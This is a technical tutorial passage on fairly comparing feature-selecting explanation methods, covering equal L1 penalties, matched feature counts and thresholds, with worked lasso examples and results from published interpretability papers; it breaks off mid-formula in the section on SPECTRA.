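# Comparing feature-selecting explanation methods fairly: equal L1 penalties, equal feature counts and tuned thresholds

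## What is being compared, and why the number of features must be controlled

Feature localization means finding which parts of an input, or features, a prediction depends on. Features may be the pixels or patches of an image, the words of a review or the columns of a table. A radiologist may want to know which region of a chest X-ray led a classifier to report an enlarged heart, and a loan applicant may want to know which columns of the application led to a refusal. Many explanation methods return a subset of the input, and two methods often return different subsets for the same input. To compare them, the usual test hides everything outside each subset and measures how well a predictor recovers the label, or the model's output, from what remains. Larger subsets tend to do better on this test even when their features are not better chosen, so a fair comparison has to control how many features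 each method keeps.

Localization is only one kind of explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes attribution, which splits a single prediction into per-feature contributions, from explanations by example or by rule. It also warns that most attribution methods compute associations, not the effect of intervening on a feature. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), an attribution is a vector with one score per input dimension, and sparse methods also identify a subset. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, treat the subset as the explanation and represent it as a vector with a one or zero for each feature. Their definition also covers rankings cut off at a threshold, so quite different methods can be compared.

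### Three families of selection method

One family trains a selector network together with a predictor network. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known example, L2X. Its selector takes the whole input and assigns each feature a weight. Its predictor receives only the selected features and has to reproduce the output of the model being explained. Training adjusts both networks to maximise a lower bound on the mutual information between the selected features and that output, which measures how much the features reduce uncertainty about the output. The user chooses k, the number of features to select. Chen and colleagues selected ten words from film reviews that averaged 231 words, and four of the 49 patches in images of handwritten digits. During training, L2X makes k random draws, which can pick the same feature more than once, so it may select fewer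 than k distinct features. At explanation time, it selects the k features with the largest weights.

INVASE belongs to the same family but doesn't fix the number of features, k. *INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and Schaar) combines a selector, a predictor and a baseline network to choose subsets whose size varies between inputs, with a penalty that keeps them small. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) writes the training objective as the log-probability of the correct label minus λ times the number of features kept, omitting a baseline term that only stabilizes training. The same paper introduces REAL-X, which has the same kind of penalty but trains its predictor on random masks that keep each feature with probability one half. *Copula for Instance-wise Feature Selection and Ranking* (Peng, Fang and Li, 2023) compares the two designs, one requiring every mask to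 contain exactly k ones and the other adding λ times the average L1 norm of the masks to the loss. For a mask of ones and zeros, the L1 norm is the number of ones, which is why some authors describe INVASE's penalty as L1 and others as a count.

A different family of methods optimises a mask for one input at a time, with no selector to train. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019), the user fixes the mask's area, say a tenth of a photograph, and an optimiser searches among smooth masks of that area for the one that maximises the model's output. The user can instead set a minimum output, such as a given fraction of the output on the intact photograph, and search for the smallest mask that reaches it, in which case the search determines the mask's size.

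Scoring methods assign a number to every feature but don't select a subset. The simplest takes the gradient of the class output with respect to each pixel. LIME perturbs the input at random and fits a sparse linear model to the resulting outputs. SHAP estimates Shapley values, a game-theory rule for dividing a total among the players who produced it, which here are the features. To select features from these scores, the experimenter keeps every feature above a threshold or keeps the top k, such as the 50 pixels with the largest gradients. The comparison therefore tests this selection rule as well as the scores, even though the scoring method's inventors may never have specified one.

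### Terms for the size of a selection

A mask is a vector with one entry per feature. It is binary if each feature is either kept or dropped, and soft if entries may lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The selection rate is the fraction of features kept, and the budget is the number or fraction of features that a method may select. The penalty coefficient, λ, sets how much prediction loss a method trades for a smaller mask. The threshold, τ, is the score above which a feature counts as selected. An evaluator is the predictor used to measure the quality of a selection. Retained performance is how well the evaluator predicts the label or the model's output from the selected features alone.

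Authors use "sparsity" in two opposite senses, and *From Pixels to Perception* (Vandenhirtz and Vogt, 2025) uses both. Its "sparsity level" is the share of pixels that a mask may keep, yet a mask of "high sparsity" is one that hides most of the image. On its own, "20% sparsity" could therefore mean that a mask keeps 20% of the input or 80%. (The paper also writes τ for the share of pixels, not for a cut-off on scores.) "Selection rate", which *Explainability as statistical inference* (Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues, 2023) uses for the proportion of features sampled, is unambiguous.

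### Why larger selections tend to score higher

Suppose a method uses the same subset S of features for every input. Let R(S) be the lowest error that any predictor can reach from the features in S, with unlimited data and no restriction on the predictor's form. Now add a feature to get a larger subset T. Every predictor that works on S also works on T, since it can ignore the extra feature. So R(T) ≤ R(S), which means that adding a feature cannot raise the lowest achievable error, even if the feature is worthless.

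The argument holds only if the same features are selected for every input. When the selection changes with the input, the choice of features can itself reveal the label, so a tiny selection may score higher than a large one. Puli and colleagues point out that a constant selection cannot reveal the label in this way.

An invented example shows how much the number of features alone can matter. A table has twelve yes/no columns and a yes/no label, with both answers equally common. Three of the columns agree with the label 75% of the time and the other nine 70% of the time, and the columns err independently. Method A ranks the three better columns first, and Method B ranks them last. The evaluator is ideal, which here means it takes a majority vote.

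| | Three columns kept | Seven columns kept |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 84.4% | 90.0% |
| Method B | 78.4% | 87.4% |

Method A ranks the columns better and scores higher than method B when both keep three columns or both keep seven. But if A's designers report three columns and B's report seven, B scores higher, 87.4% to 84.4%, even though every column B kept is worse than every column A kept.

With finite data the rule R(T) ≤ R(S) can fail, because the predictor is fitted to a sample and is not the best possible one. An example is least squares without an intercept, fitted to 50 rows of independent Gaussian columns, five of which carry all the signal. The expected squared error on new data is the noise variance times (1 + p/(50 − p − 1)), where p is the number of columns in the fit. This error is 11% above the noise variance with only the five useful columns, and 69% above it when fifteen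 useless columns are added.

It can also fail when the evaluator is the original model, frozen, with hidden features set to zero. As Jethani and colleagues note, masked inputs come from a different distribution than the training data, so the model's output on them is not guaranteed to be sensible. For example, a frozen model might classify by the sign of x₁ + x₂ − x₃ on data where x₂ always equals x₃ and the label is the sign of x₁. The model is still always right when only x₁ is kept, but when x₁ and x₂ are kept, x₃ no longer cancels x₂, and accuracy falls to 75% if x₁ and x₂ are independent standard Gaussians. People can also serve as frozen evaluators. Chen and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge the sentiment of reviews, and the workers agreed with the model on 84.4% of reviews when shown ten selected words, against 83.3% when shown the full text. I would not rely on that gap, since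 a sample of 500 reviews gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, but it does not suggest that the other couple of hundred words helped.

These exceptions weaken the link between size and score but don't remove it, and published comparisons do not always control for size. Jethani and colleagues tested REAL-X against L2X and INVASE on synthetic tables of eleven columns, choosing for each method the k or λ that gave the highest accuracy. In their first dataset, either three or five columns determine the label, depending on the sign of the eleventh column. REAL-X selected 98.4% of the relevant columns and INVASE 80.6%, while irrelevant columns made up 10.7% of REAL-X's selections and 1.3% of INVASE's. With four relevant columns on average, those rates imply that REAL-X selected roughly 4.4 columns per input and INVASE roughly 3.3. REAL-X therefore had higher retained performance (an AUROC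 of 0.774 against 0.740, where 0.5 is chance) but used about a third more columns.

The number of columns selected is probably not the whole explanation, since L2X kept about four and reached only 0.742. Much of the difference is in the eleventh column, a relevant one that REAL-X always selected and INVASE selected for 41% of inputs. Still, we can't tell from the published figures how much of the difference is due to choosing better columns and how much to choosing more of them. Senetaire and colleagues later used synthetic data of the same kind and fixed the selection rate to compare settings on the same "credit". They ran every setting at each number of columns from two to nine, which gives a curve for each setting instead of a single point.

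### Explaining the data or explaining a model

Matching the number of selected features does not help if two methods select features for different purposes. One may look for features that predict the true label, and the other for features that predict a particular model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Jethani and colleagues define the goal of selection broadly enough to cover both cases. The selected features should predict the target as well as the full input does, and the target may follow either the population's distribution or a trained model's. Senetaire and colleagues call these two cases "In-Situ" and "Post-Hoc", respectively.

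When the model errs, the words that explain its output may not be the words that explain the true label. The film-review classifier in Chen and colleagues' experiment was right on about 90% of test reviews, but it labelled one of the negative reviews in their paper positive. An explanation of the model should select the words that produced that output, even though selecting them would be a mistake in an explanation of the data. Chen and colleagues measure retained performance as agreement with the model's own output (about 91% from ten words), whereas Jethani and colleagues report accuracy against true labels, so the two kinds of figure don't belong in one ranking.

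Explaining the model also differs from explaining the data when features duplicate each other. Suppose a table lists both monthly and annual income, and a model uses only the annual figure. Either column would help explain the data, but only the annual one explains the model. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) examines this difference for Shapley values in two cases. In the first, loan applicants want to know why the model decided as it did, and the "interventional" variant was more effective for changing the model's prediction. In the second, biologists want to know what holds in nature, and the "observational" variant recovered more of the true features from a sparse model.

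The variants differ in how they fill in hidden features. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes the trade-off between two approaches. One queries the model on any combination of values, including combinations that never occur. The other draws hidden values from their distribution given the visible ones, so it inherits any errors in the estimate of that distribution. The choice between them can determine which of the two questions a method answers.

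### The decisions a comparison requires

Once the target is fixed, the experimenter first chooses what to hold equal: λ, the number of features, or the rule that sets the threshold. Using the same λ is easy but does not make the selections equal in size, because λ weighs the L1 penalty on the mask against a loss that differs between methods. Vandenhirtz and Vogt instead matched every competing selection method to the size of the selections that their own method, P2P, produced on each dataset.

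Methods also differ in how they turn scores or soft masks into binary masks. P2P keeps regions whose selection probability exceeds 0.5, whereas Senetaire and colleagues sample a hundred masks per input and average the results. Leaving a mask soft can make the budget meaningless. COMET, for example, uses soft masks that dim the unimportant pixels of an image without removing them. Vandenhirtz and Vogt inverted these masks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, so that the supposedly important pixels were dimmed instead. Accuracy was 95.1%, compared with 94.4% with the original masks, so the classifier was evidently using the dimmed pixels as well.

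The third decision is which evaluator to use. It can be the frozen model, a new predictor trained on each method's selections, or one shared evaluator trained on randomly masked inputs. The same selections can rank differently under each.

The comparison also includes three baselines. The full input shows roughly how much performance a selection could retain. A single subset for the whole dataset, such as the one that the LASSO (a linear regression with an L1 penalty) selects, shows whether choosing features separately for each input improved the result. An uninformed mask of the same size shows how much of the score depends on localization, which can be very little on images. Vandenhirtz and Vogt gave a classifier an evenly spaced fifth of the pixels of each CIFAR-10 image, and its accuracy was 94.6%, compared with 95.8% on the whole image and 94.5% on P2P's selections. On ImageNet, a collection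 of photographs in 1,000 classes, an evenly spaced half of the pixels gave 70.7%, two points more than P2P with the same number of pixels. Accuracy at a matched size was therefore no evidence that P2P had located anything, and Vandenhirtz and Vogt also measured how much of each mask fell on the object in the picture.

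## Setting equal L1 penalties

The simplest way to treat two selection methods alike is to give them the same penalty coefficient, λ, which most software lets the user set directly. Two methods with equal λ can still keep different numbers of features, and so can two copies of one method if they scale the loss differently.

### λ as a rate of exchange

A method with an L1 penalty minimises

L(w) + λ‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ = |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₚ|.

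L is the prediction loss, and w holds the p penalized numbers, such as the coefficients of a linear model or the entries of a mask. The two terms must have the same unit to be added, so λ is an amount of loss per unit of L1 norm. For a binary mask, the norm is the number of features kept, so λ is the penalty for each kept feature. At the optimum, dropping any kept feature would raise the loss by at least λ, and adding any dropped feature would lower it by at most λ. If the weights vary continuously, each weight moves away from zero until a further small step would reduce the loss at a rate of exactly λ. A weight stays at zero if moving it off zero would reduce the loss at a rate below λ.

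The penalised problem has a constrained counterpart: minimise L(w) subject to ‖w‖₁ ≤ t. Here the user sets the limit t, and the penalty weight λ follows from it. Every solution of the penalised problem also solves the constrained one with t equal to the solution's norm, because any w with a lower loss and no larger a norm would also have a lower penalised total. When L is convex, the converse holds, so every t has a matching λ. This λ is the rate at which the lowest achievable loss, L*(t), falls as t grows, or λ = −dL*/dt.

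Equal λ doesn't produce equal sizes, because each method has its own curve of loss against size and stops where that curve's slope has flattened to λ. One method may reach that slope after two features and another after two hundred.

### Soft thresholding, and how shrinkage differs from selection

The lasso has an exact solution when its columns are orthonormal, meaning uncorrelated and of unit length. Write bⱼ for the coefficient that feature j would have without a penalty, and let the loss be half the squared error. Apart from a constant, the objective then splits into separate problems, one for each feature:

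½(wⱼ − bⱼ)² + λ|wⱼ|.

For positive wⱼ the derivative is wⱼ − bⱼ + λ, which is zero at wⱼ = bⱼ − λ. If bⱼ is smaller than λ, that point is not positive and the minimum is at zero. Negative coefficients behave in the same way with the signs reversed, so the solution is

wⱼ = sign(bⱼ) · max(|bⱼ| − λ, 0).

This rule, called soft thresholding, sets every coefficient of size λ or less to zero (selection) and moves every other coefficient towards zero by λ (shrinkage).

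Suppose the unpenalised coefficients are 3.0, 2.2, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.3. The last two columns of the table give the variance explained by the selected features as a share of the variance explained by all five, first with the shrunken coefficients and then after an ordinary least-squares refit.

| Setting | Coefficients | Features kept | Variance explained, shrunken | Variance explained, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
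| No penalty | 3.0, 2.2, 1.2, 0.6, 0.3 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| λ = 1 | 2.0, 1.2, 0.2, 0, 0 | 3 | 78% | 97% |
| λ = 2, or λ = 1 with the loss halved | 1.0, 0.2, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 37% | 88% |

The last row has two descriptions because minimising ½L + ‖w‖₁ gives the same answer as minimising L + 2‖w‖₁. Halving the loss, perhaps by averaging over two terms instead of adding them, therefore has the same effect as doubling λ. A reader who saw only "λ = 1" beside each result would conclude that the second method was much worse, at 37% against 78%, although both are the same lasso on the same data.

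Shrinkage, rather than the lasso's choice of features, accounts for 32 of the 41 points in that gap. Refitting restores the selected coefficients to their unpenalised values and reduces the gap to nine points, which come from dropping the third feature. A comparison of selections should therefore pass the selected features, at their original values, to a predictor that the penalty has not shrunk, instead of scoring the penalised model's own predictions.

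Some penalties select features by the same rule as the lasso but shrink the coefficients less. *A Short Note of Comparison between Convex and Non-convex Penalized Likelihood* (Du, 2025) compares the lasso with two of them, SCAD and MCP, whose slope is λ at zero but falls to zero for large coefficients. With λ = 1 and its second parameter at the usual 3.7, SCAD turns the five coefficients above into 2.59, 1.32, 0.20, 0 and 0. It keeps the same three features as the lasso but explains 85% of the variance instead of 78%. After refitting, both explain 97%.

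Du also simulated 200 rows and 1,000 columns, ten of which had a true coefficient of 1 and the rest 0. The lasso's estimation error was lowest at λ = 0.12, where it selected far more than ten features. Reducing the selection to ten required a λ above 0.35, where the error was high. With orthogonal columns, a λ of 0.35 would cut each true coefficient from 1 to 0.65. SCAD and MCP reached ten features without the extra error. Du tested only one simulated design, but this conflict is expected with soft thresholding, because the λ that removes the useless features also shrinks the useful ones.

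When features are correlated, shrinkage also affects which ones the lasso selects. Let x₁ and x₂ be uncorrelated columns of unit length, let the target be exactly x₁ + x₂, and let x₃ have a correlation of 0.6 with each of x₁ and x₂. If the penalty shrinks the first two coefficients by δ, it leaves δ(x₁ + x₂) unexplained. The inner product of x₃ with that remainder is 1.2δ, compared with δ for x₁ and for x₂, so adding x₃ lowers the lasso's objective. The lasso selects x₃ at every positive λ low enough for any feature to be selected, even though an unpenalized refit on all three columns would give x₃ a coefficient of zero.

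### What changes the meaning of λ

Papers scale the squared-error loss differently, so their λ values are not directly comparable. Du divides the squared error by twice the number of rows. Freijeiro-González, Febrero-Bande and González-Manteiga (2025), in *Guidelines for LASSO and derivatives use under different dependence and scale structures*, sum the squared errors without dividing. With 200 rows, Du's λ of 0.12 is a λ of 48 in their convention. The factor of one half is easy to lose even within a single paper. Freijeiro-González and colleagues correctly derive a cut-off of λ/2 for their own objective, but the formula they quote for orthonormal columns has a cut-off of λ, which belongs to the halved loss. Doubling the dataset at a fixed λ roughly halves the penalty on a feature relative to what the feature contributes if the loss is a sum over rows, but leaves it the same if the loss is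 an average.

The weights in a combined loss also change the relative strength of an L1 penalty. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability* (Phang, Park and Geras, 2020) trains a network called a masker to produce a mask for each image. Some versions use a single loss with a weight of 1, and others use two losses with a weight of ½ each. As the objective is written, the penalty keeps its full weight in both cases, so an L1 coefficient of 10 is twice as large relative to each loss in the two-loss versions as it is in the single-loss versions.

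Feature scale matters because the penalty applies to the coefficient, not to the feature's contribution to the prediction. If a column records length in decimetres instead of metres, its values are ten times larger, so the same contribution needs only a tenth of the coefficient and incurs a tenth of the penalty. Freijeiro-González and colleagues show that, for uncorrelated columns, a column's cut-off is inversely proportional to its scale. In the example above, the fourth feature had an unpenalised coefficient of 0.6 and dropped out at λ = 1. If it were recorded in units that made its values ten times larger, its cut-off would be 0.1 on the old scale, and the lasso would keep it.

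The usual way to put columns on the same scale is to standardise each to unit variance. Freijeiro-González and colleagues warn that this can disturb the dependence between correlated columns and lead the lasso to wrong selections. But for a comparison at equal λ, it matters more that both methods receive the same columns on the same scale. Two lasso variants, the adaptive lasso and SLOPE, apply a different λ to each feature, so they have no single λ to match with the plain lasso's.

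The number of features matters in two ways. First, it can change the size of the penalty. If an image doubles its resolution in both directions, the same region contains four times as many pixels, so its penalty quadruples if the penalty sums the mask but stays the same if it averages the mask. Second, it changes how many useless features are selected by chance. Suppose the unpenalised coefficients of useless, orthonormal columns vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. At λ = 2, about 4.6% of them pass the threshold by chance, or roughly five columns out of 100 and 455 out of 10,000. Keeping the number at five among 10,000 columns would take a λ of about 3.5. Raff and Holt (2026), in *Simpler Methods Work Better for L1 Penalized Logistic Models and Large Datasets*, consider it relatively unnecessary to adjust the penalty for the number of columns, since the L1 norm already sums over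 them and is meant to be robust to useless ones. Leaving the penalty unadjusted may be sensible for prediction, but it doesn't keep the number of selected features constant.

The penalty may also apply to different quantities. In a linear model, λ is the penalty per unit of coefficient size, so two features with coefficients of 0.1 are penalized less than one with a coefficient of 3. On a soft mask, λ is the penalty per unit of mask value, so a hundred pixels at 0.1 are penalized as much as ten pixels at 1. INVASE and REAL-X have selectors that keep each feature with some probability, and λ multiplies the sum of those probabilities, which is the expected number of features kept. This penalty does not depend on how large a weight the predictor gives each feature.

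The Variational Garrote, which Soh, Lee and colleagues (2025) revisit in *Variational Garrote for Statistical Physics-based Sparse and Robust Variable Selection*, is another method of this last kind. It is a linear regression in which each feature has an on/off switch, and its penalty coefficient, γ, sets the prior odds that a switch is on at e^(−γ). With γ = 3, each feature starts with a probability of about 5%. The weights themselves have a flat prior, so the method has no direct penalty on large coefficients. A γ of 3 and a lasso λ of 3 have nothing in common but the digit. (The printed loss subtracts the γ term where the stated prior implies adding it, so anyone who reimplements the method should check that a larger γ really does select fewer features.)

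Finally, a model may multiply two factors together, so that enlarging one and reducing the other in proportion leaves every prediction unchanged. Álvarez-Rodríguez, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Additive Models Disentangling Feature, Topology, and Interactions*, work through a case in which a function A of a node's features multiplies a function B of the patterns around the node. Replacing A by γA and B by B/γ, for any nonzero γ (unrelated to the garrote's γ), does not change the output. If the penalty applied only to A, training could make the penalty negligible by making γ tiny, whatever the value of λ.

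Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues penalise both factors instead. If the factors have L1 sizes R_A and R_B, multiplying the first by γ and dividing the second by γ gives a penalty of |γ|R_A + R_B/|γ|. This is smallest when the two terms are equal, where it is 2√(R_A R_B). With sizes of 8 and 2, for example, the penalty starts at 10 and falls to 8 once both terms equal 4. This fixes the scale, but doubling the strength of the product raises the minimum penalty by a factor of only √2, whereas it would double an L1 penalty on the product itself.

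Masks have the same problem when they are trained together with a predictor. Dividing a soft mask by ten and multiplying the predictor's first-layer weights by ten leaves the output unchanged but cuts the penalty by 90%. Using a binary mask prevents this, and so does freezing the predictor, since its weights then can't grow to compensate.

### Attempts to equalise penalties in published work

One response is to adjust λ until the penalty terms are about equally large. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, trained CIFAR-10 image classifiers with a penalty on the input gradients, which measure how strongly the output reacts to each pixel. Ross compared an L1 penalty with a squared L2 penalty and multiplied λ by 100 for the L1 network "to equalize penalty magnitudes". A fixed factor can equalize them at only one gradient size. If every gradient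 entry has size g, the sum of absolute values is 1/g times the sum of squares, so the ratio rises from 10 to 100 as g falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The penalty shrinks the gradients during training, so the factor needed changes too.

Matching magnitudes is a reasonable way to find a starting value for λ, but even a perfect match would have equalised only the penalties, not the number of pixels selected. Ross found that the L1 networks' gradients were not significantly sparser than the L2 networks'.

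Another common practice is to report λ as a fraction of λmax, the smallest penalty at which every weight is zero. This removes the effect of the loss's scale, because multiplying the loss by a constant multiplies λmax by the same constant, so the same fraction gives the same solution. But the same fraction can keep different numbers of features in different datasets. The dataset in the table has a λmax of 3.0, and a second dataset whose five unpenalised coefficients are all 1.5 has a λmax of 1.5. At half of λmax, the lasso keeps two features in the first dataset and all five in the second. Equal λ also gives unequal counts, and which dataset keeps more features can depend on the λ chosen. At λ = 1 the lasso keeps three features in the first dataset and five in the second, but at λ = 2 it keeps two and none. The constrained form has the same problem, since t = 3.4 also gives three features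 and five.

Raff and Holt found the same thing on a much larger scale when they tested programs for fitting logistic regression with an L1 penalty. They object that reporting λ/λmax hides how few features the models keep, because the number of nonzero weights has "no pre-defined relationship" with the scaling of the penalty. Their setting, C, multiplies the loss, so a larger C means a weaker penalty. The counts below are from Liblinear, a widely used program.

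| Dataset | Columns | Features kept at C = 0.01 | Features kept at C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webspam | 16.6 million | 50 | 1,597 |
| kddb | 29.9 million | 8,509 | 1,775,533 |

Weakening the penalty by a factor of 100 multiplied the number of features kept by 32 on Webspam and by 209 on kddb. The number also depends on the program used. On gisette, a smaller dataset, five programs kept between 631 and 2,392 features at C = 1, although their accuracies were all between 97.9% and 98.2%. The programs were meant to solve the same convex problem, so much of the spread probably arises because they stop at different points. Raff and Holt recommend reporting the number of nonzero weights alongside accuracy, and plotting results either against that number or over a wide range of C.

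Experiments by Phang and colleagues show how much mask sizes can vary when only one design choice changes. Each masker reads the internal activations of a ResNet-50 image classifier, whose layers fall into five blocks. They trained new maskers that could read only some of the blocks, without changing the penalty coefficients. They did this once with a fixed classifier and once with a pool of classifiers that kept training on masked images. The coefficients differed between the two columns of the next table but not within a column.

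| Blocks the masker reads | Average mask, fixed classifier | Average mask, pool of classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.0% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 61.5% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 51.6% | 54.9% |
| 4 | 41.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 40.9% | 48.5% |
| 4 and 5 | 37.8% | 46.4% |

With the fixed classifier, localization error fell from 48.2% for the masker that read block 1 to 36.1% for the one that read blocks 4 and 5. But the first masker kept 84% of the image, and a mask that keeps everything has an error of 50.9%, so part of the improvement may reflect smaller masks. Smaller masks probably don't explain all of it, because a second measure, which compares the ranking of the pixels with the true object across all thresholds, also rose from 34.9 to 58.1. With the pool of classifiers, the maskers that read only block 1 or block 2 collapsed to nearly empty masks, and on this second measure they scored no better than a mask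 that keeps the whole image.

When the masker has to preserve the classifier's answer, Phang and colleagues apply the L1 penalty only to images that the classifier still gets right after masking. This prevents the penalty from shrinking masks that already remove too much. But at the same nominal λ, a masker that succeeds on 60% of images is penalized only 60% as often as one that succeeds on all of them. Two papers could also report the same λ but differ in this rule, and a table of hyperparameters wouldn't show the difference.

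Soh and colleagues compared the Variational Garrote with the lasso and with ridge regression, which penalises squared weights and never sets one exactly to zero. Because the three penalties have different forms, they plotted prediction error against a common measure, the average mask value over all features, instead of matching coefficients. The garrote supplies mask values directly. For the lasso, they set the mask to 1 for weights beyond the "elbow" in the histogram of weights. For ridge, they set it to 1 for weights above a floor taken from the smallest weights in unpenalised regressions.

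On simulated data with 256 features and 256 rows, ridge had the lowest error when 192 features truly mattered, the lasso when 80 did, and the garrote when only five did. A comparison using one setting of each penalty on one dataset could therefore have favoured any of the three. The common measure also has a weakness, since each method reaches it by a different rule, and changing a method's cut-off would shift its curve sideways. Still, unlike λ and γ, it gives the horizontal axis the same meaning for every method.

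Researchers also compare sparse autoencoders at equal feature counts. These networks decompose a model's internal activations into a large dictionary of features, of which only a few are active (nonzero) on any one input. Some designs penalise the L1 norm of the feature activations, while others, called TopK, keep the k largest and need no penalty. In the L1 designs, halving every feature activation and doubling the decoder, the matrix that rebuilds the original activations, leaves the reconstruction unchanged and halves the penalty. Holding the decoder's columns at unit length prevents this, but the penalty still shrinks the remaining activations, and a TopK autoencoder has no λ to match. The number of active features means the same thing in every design, so it is the natural quantity to hold equal. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), for instance, tested designs at k = 40, 80, 150 and 320 in *Stable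 and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*. Designs with equal k can still differ in how many of the dictionary's features are usable. At k = 40, adding a penalty on squared weights cut that number from 16,384 to 1,699.

### When equal λ is legitimate

Equal λ is a fair condition when both methods minimise the same objective. They need the same loss, measured against the same target and summed or averaged in the same way. The penalty must apply to the same quantity, with inputs scaled the same way, and neither method should be able to avoid it by rescaling. Any rule that switches the penalty off for some examples must be the same for both. Two programs that fit the same lasso meet these conditions, and so do two selector networks that feed the same frozen predictor. INVASE and REAL-X nearly meet them because they share a loss and a penalty, but their predictors train on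 different masks. The same selection can therefore have a different loss in each, so the two methods can select different numbers of features at the same λ.

When the conditions hold, each method can select a different number of features, and the right score is the whole objective on new data, including the penalty, because the methods were trained to minimize both the loss and the penalty. Suppose method A has a loss of 0.30 with ten features and method B has a loss of 0.36 with six. With a penalty of λ per feature, A's total is 0.30 + 10λ and B's is 0.36 + 6λ. The totals are equal at λ = 0.015. Below that, A has the lower total (0.40 against 0.42 at λ = 0.01), and above it, B does (0.48 against 0.50 at λ = 0.02).

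Which method wins depends on λ, so the experimenter should fix λ before seeing the results, preferably based on what a feature costs in use. For example, a hospital that pays for every blood test can work out the cost of an extra column. Where no such cost exists, reporting the crossing point, λ = 0.015, is more informative because readers can then apply their own λ. If the loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct label, a λ of 0.015 means that each extra feature must raise the geometric mean of that probability by about 1.5% of its value to be worth keeping. The choice of λ doesn't affect the result when one method has both a lower loss and fewer features. A method with a loss of 0.29 and nine features, for instance, would beat A at every λ.

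A linear penalty can also fail to select a useful method. A third method, C, has a loss of 0.34 and uses eight features. It has a lower loss than B and fewer features than A, so neither beats it on both measures, but no λ gives C the lowest total. At λ = 0.015, where A and B tie at 0.45, C's total is 0.46. Raising λ favours B over C, and lowering it favours A over C. For a user limited to eight features, though, C is the best of the three, since A is too large and B has a higher loss. The penalised and constrained problems match perfectly only when the loss is convex in a size that varies continuously, and a feature count is discrete.

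## Setting an equal number of selected features

If a user can use only eight features, it is most relevant to compare each method's best eight. The experimenter sets the same number of features for every method and compares retained performance. Differences in how methods scale their losses then no longer affect the comparison. But many methods have no setting for the number of features, and two experimenters can mean different things by "the same number".

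### How to fix the number

Top-k selection, which keeps the k highest-scoring features of an input, works for any method that scores features. If scores can be negative, as gradients and Shapley values can, the experimenter must decide whether to sort by absolute value, which keeps features that count against the prediction as well as those that support it. Some methods give most features a score of exactly zero, so the last of the k places may have to be filled from tied features. Choosing among these in column order helps a method if the useful columns happen to come first, so choosing at random is safer.

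Some methods have λ as their only control. For these, the experimenter can search for the λ that gives the right size:

1. Train the method at some λ and measure how many features it keeps on validation data, using the same binary masks that the evaluator will receive.
2. Raise λ if the method keeps too many and lower it if it keeps too few, until one value of λ gives too many and another too few.
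3. Train at a λ between those two, and let it replace whichever one missed the target on the same side.
4. Repeat until the size is close enough to the target, then measure it again on the test data.

The search relies on the selection shrinking as λ rises. If the penalty counts features and training finds the true optimum, the selection never grows. Let λ₁ be smaller than λ₂, and let the optimal selections have sizes s₁ and s₂ and losses L₁ and L₂. Each selection is the best at its own λ, so L₁ + λ₁s₁ ≤ L₂ + λ₁s₂ and L₂ + λ₂s₂ ≤ L₁ + λ₂s₁. Adding these and cancelling the losses gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(s₂ − s₁) ≤ 0, so s₂ cannot exceed s₁. For the lasso, the same argument applies to the L1 norm but not to the number of nonzero coefficients. Training a neural network seldom reaches the optimum, so two runs at the same λ can select different numbers of features. Each step of the search requires a full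 training run, and Senetaire and colleagues observe that the best λ is hard to find in practice.

Lagrangian relaxation takes less compute. It treats the target size as a constraint and adjusts λ, the constraint's multiplier, during training. After each batch, the program updates λ to max(0, λ + η(size − target)), where η is a small step size, so λ rises while the method keeps too many features and falls while it keeps too few. HardKuma, published in 2019, uses Lagrangian relaxation to extract rationales, which are the words or sentences from which a model must predict a text's label.

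HardKuma doesn't always keep close to the chosen share of the text. *SPECTRA* (Guerreiro and Martins, 2021) compared it on five text datasets with methods that kept a fixed share of each text. Where the fixed share was 20%, HardKuma averaged 15% on SST (single sentences from film reviews), 19% on AgNews and 3% on IMDB, even after careful tuning. It averaged 9% on hotel reviews, where the fixed share was 15%, and 8% on beer reviews, where it was 10%. Its average on the beer reviews ranged from 0% to 17% across five random seeds. The share also varied so much during training that early stopping often favoured models that kept almost the whole text, so *SPECTRA* trained HardKuma for the full number of epochs.

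Another option is to penalise the distance from a target size. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses a penalty of λ₁ × |average selection rate − α|, where α is the target rate. *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of penalty. Unlike an L1 penalty, which always rewards a smaller mask, this penalty grows as the selection rate moves away from α in either direction.

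Penalising deviations on both sides of a target selection rate makes a large difference in practice. *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) compares two penalties with the same target rate, π. The one-sided penalty applies only when the share of sentences kept exceeds π. The two-sided penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it grows as a sentence's selection probability moves away from π in either direction. The table gives the average share of sentences in the masks that each penalty produced.

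| Dataset | Target | One-sided penalty | Two-sided penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 20% | 17% | 21% |
| MultiRC | 25% | 11% | 26% |
| Movies | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| BoolQ | 20% | 4% | 22% |
| Evidence Inference | 20% | 10% | 20% |

The one-sided penalty does not increase a mask's size once it has fallen below the target, which probably explains the 4% on BoolQ. Two methods set to 20% could therefore differ fivefold in size, so a published comparison should report the sizes the methods actually reached.

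The most reliable approach is to build the budget into the method. In SPECTRA, Guerreiro and Martins's own method, a network gives each word a score sᵢ. An optimiser then finds the mask z that maximises

Σ sᵢzᵢ + r Σ zᵢzᵢ₊₁ − ½‖z‖², subject to Σ zᵢ ≤ B.

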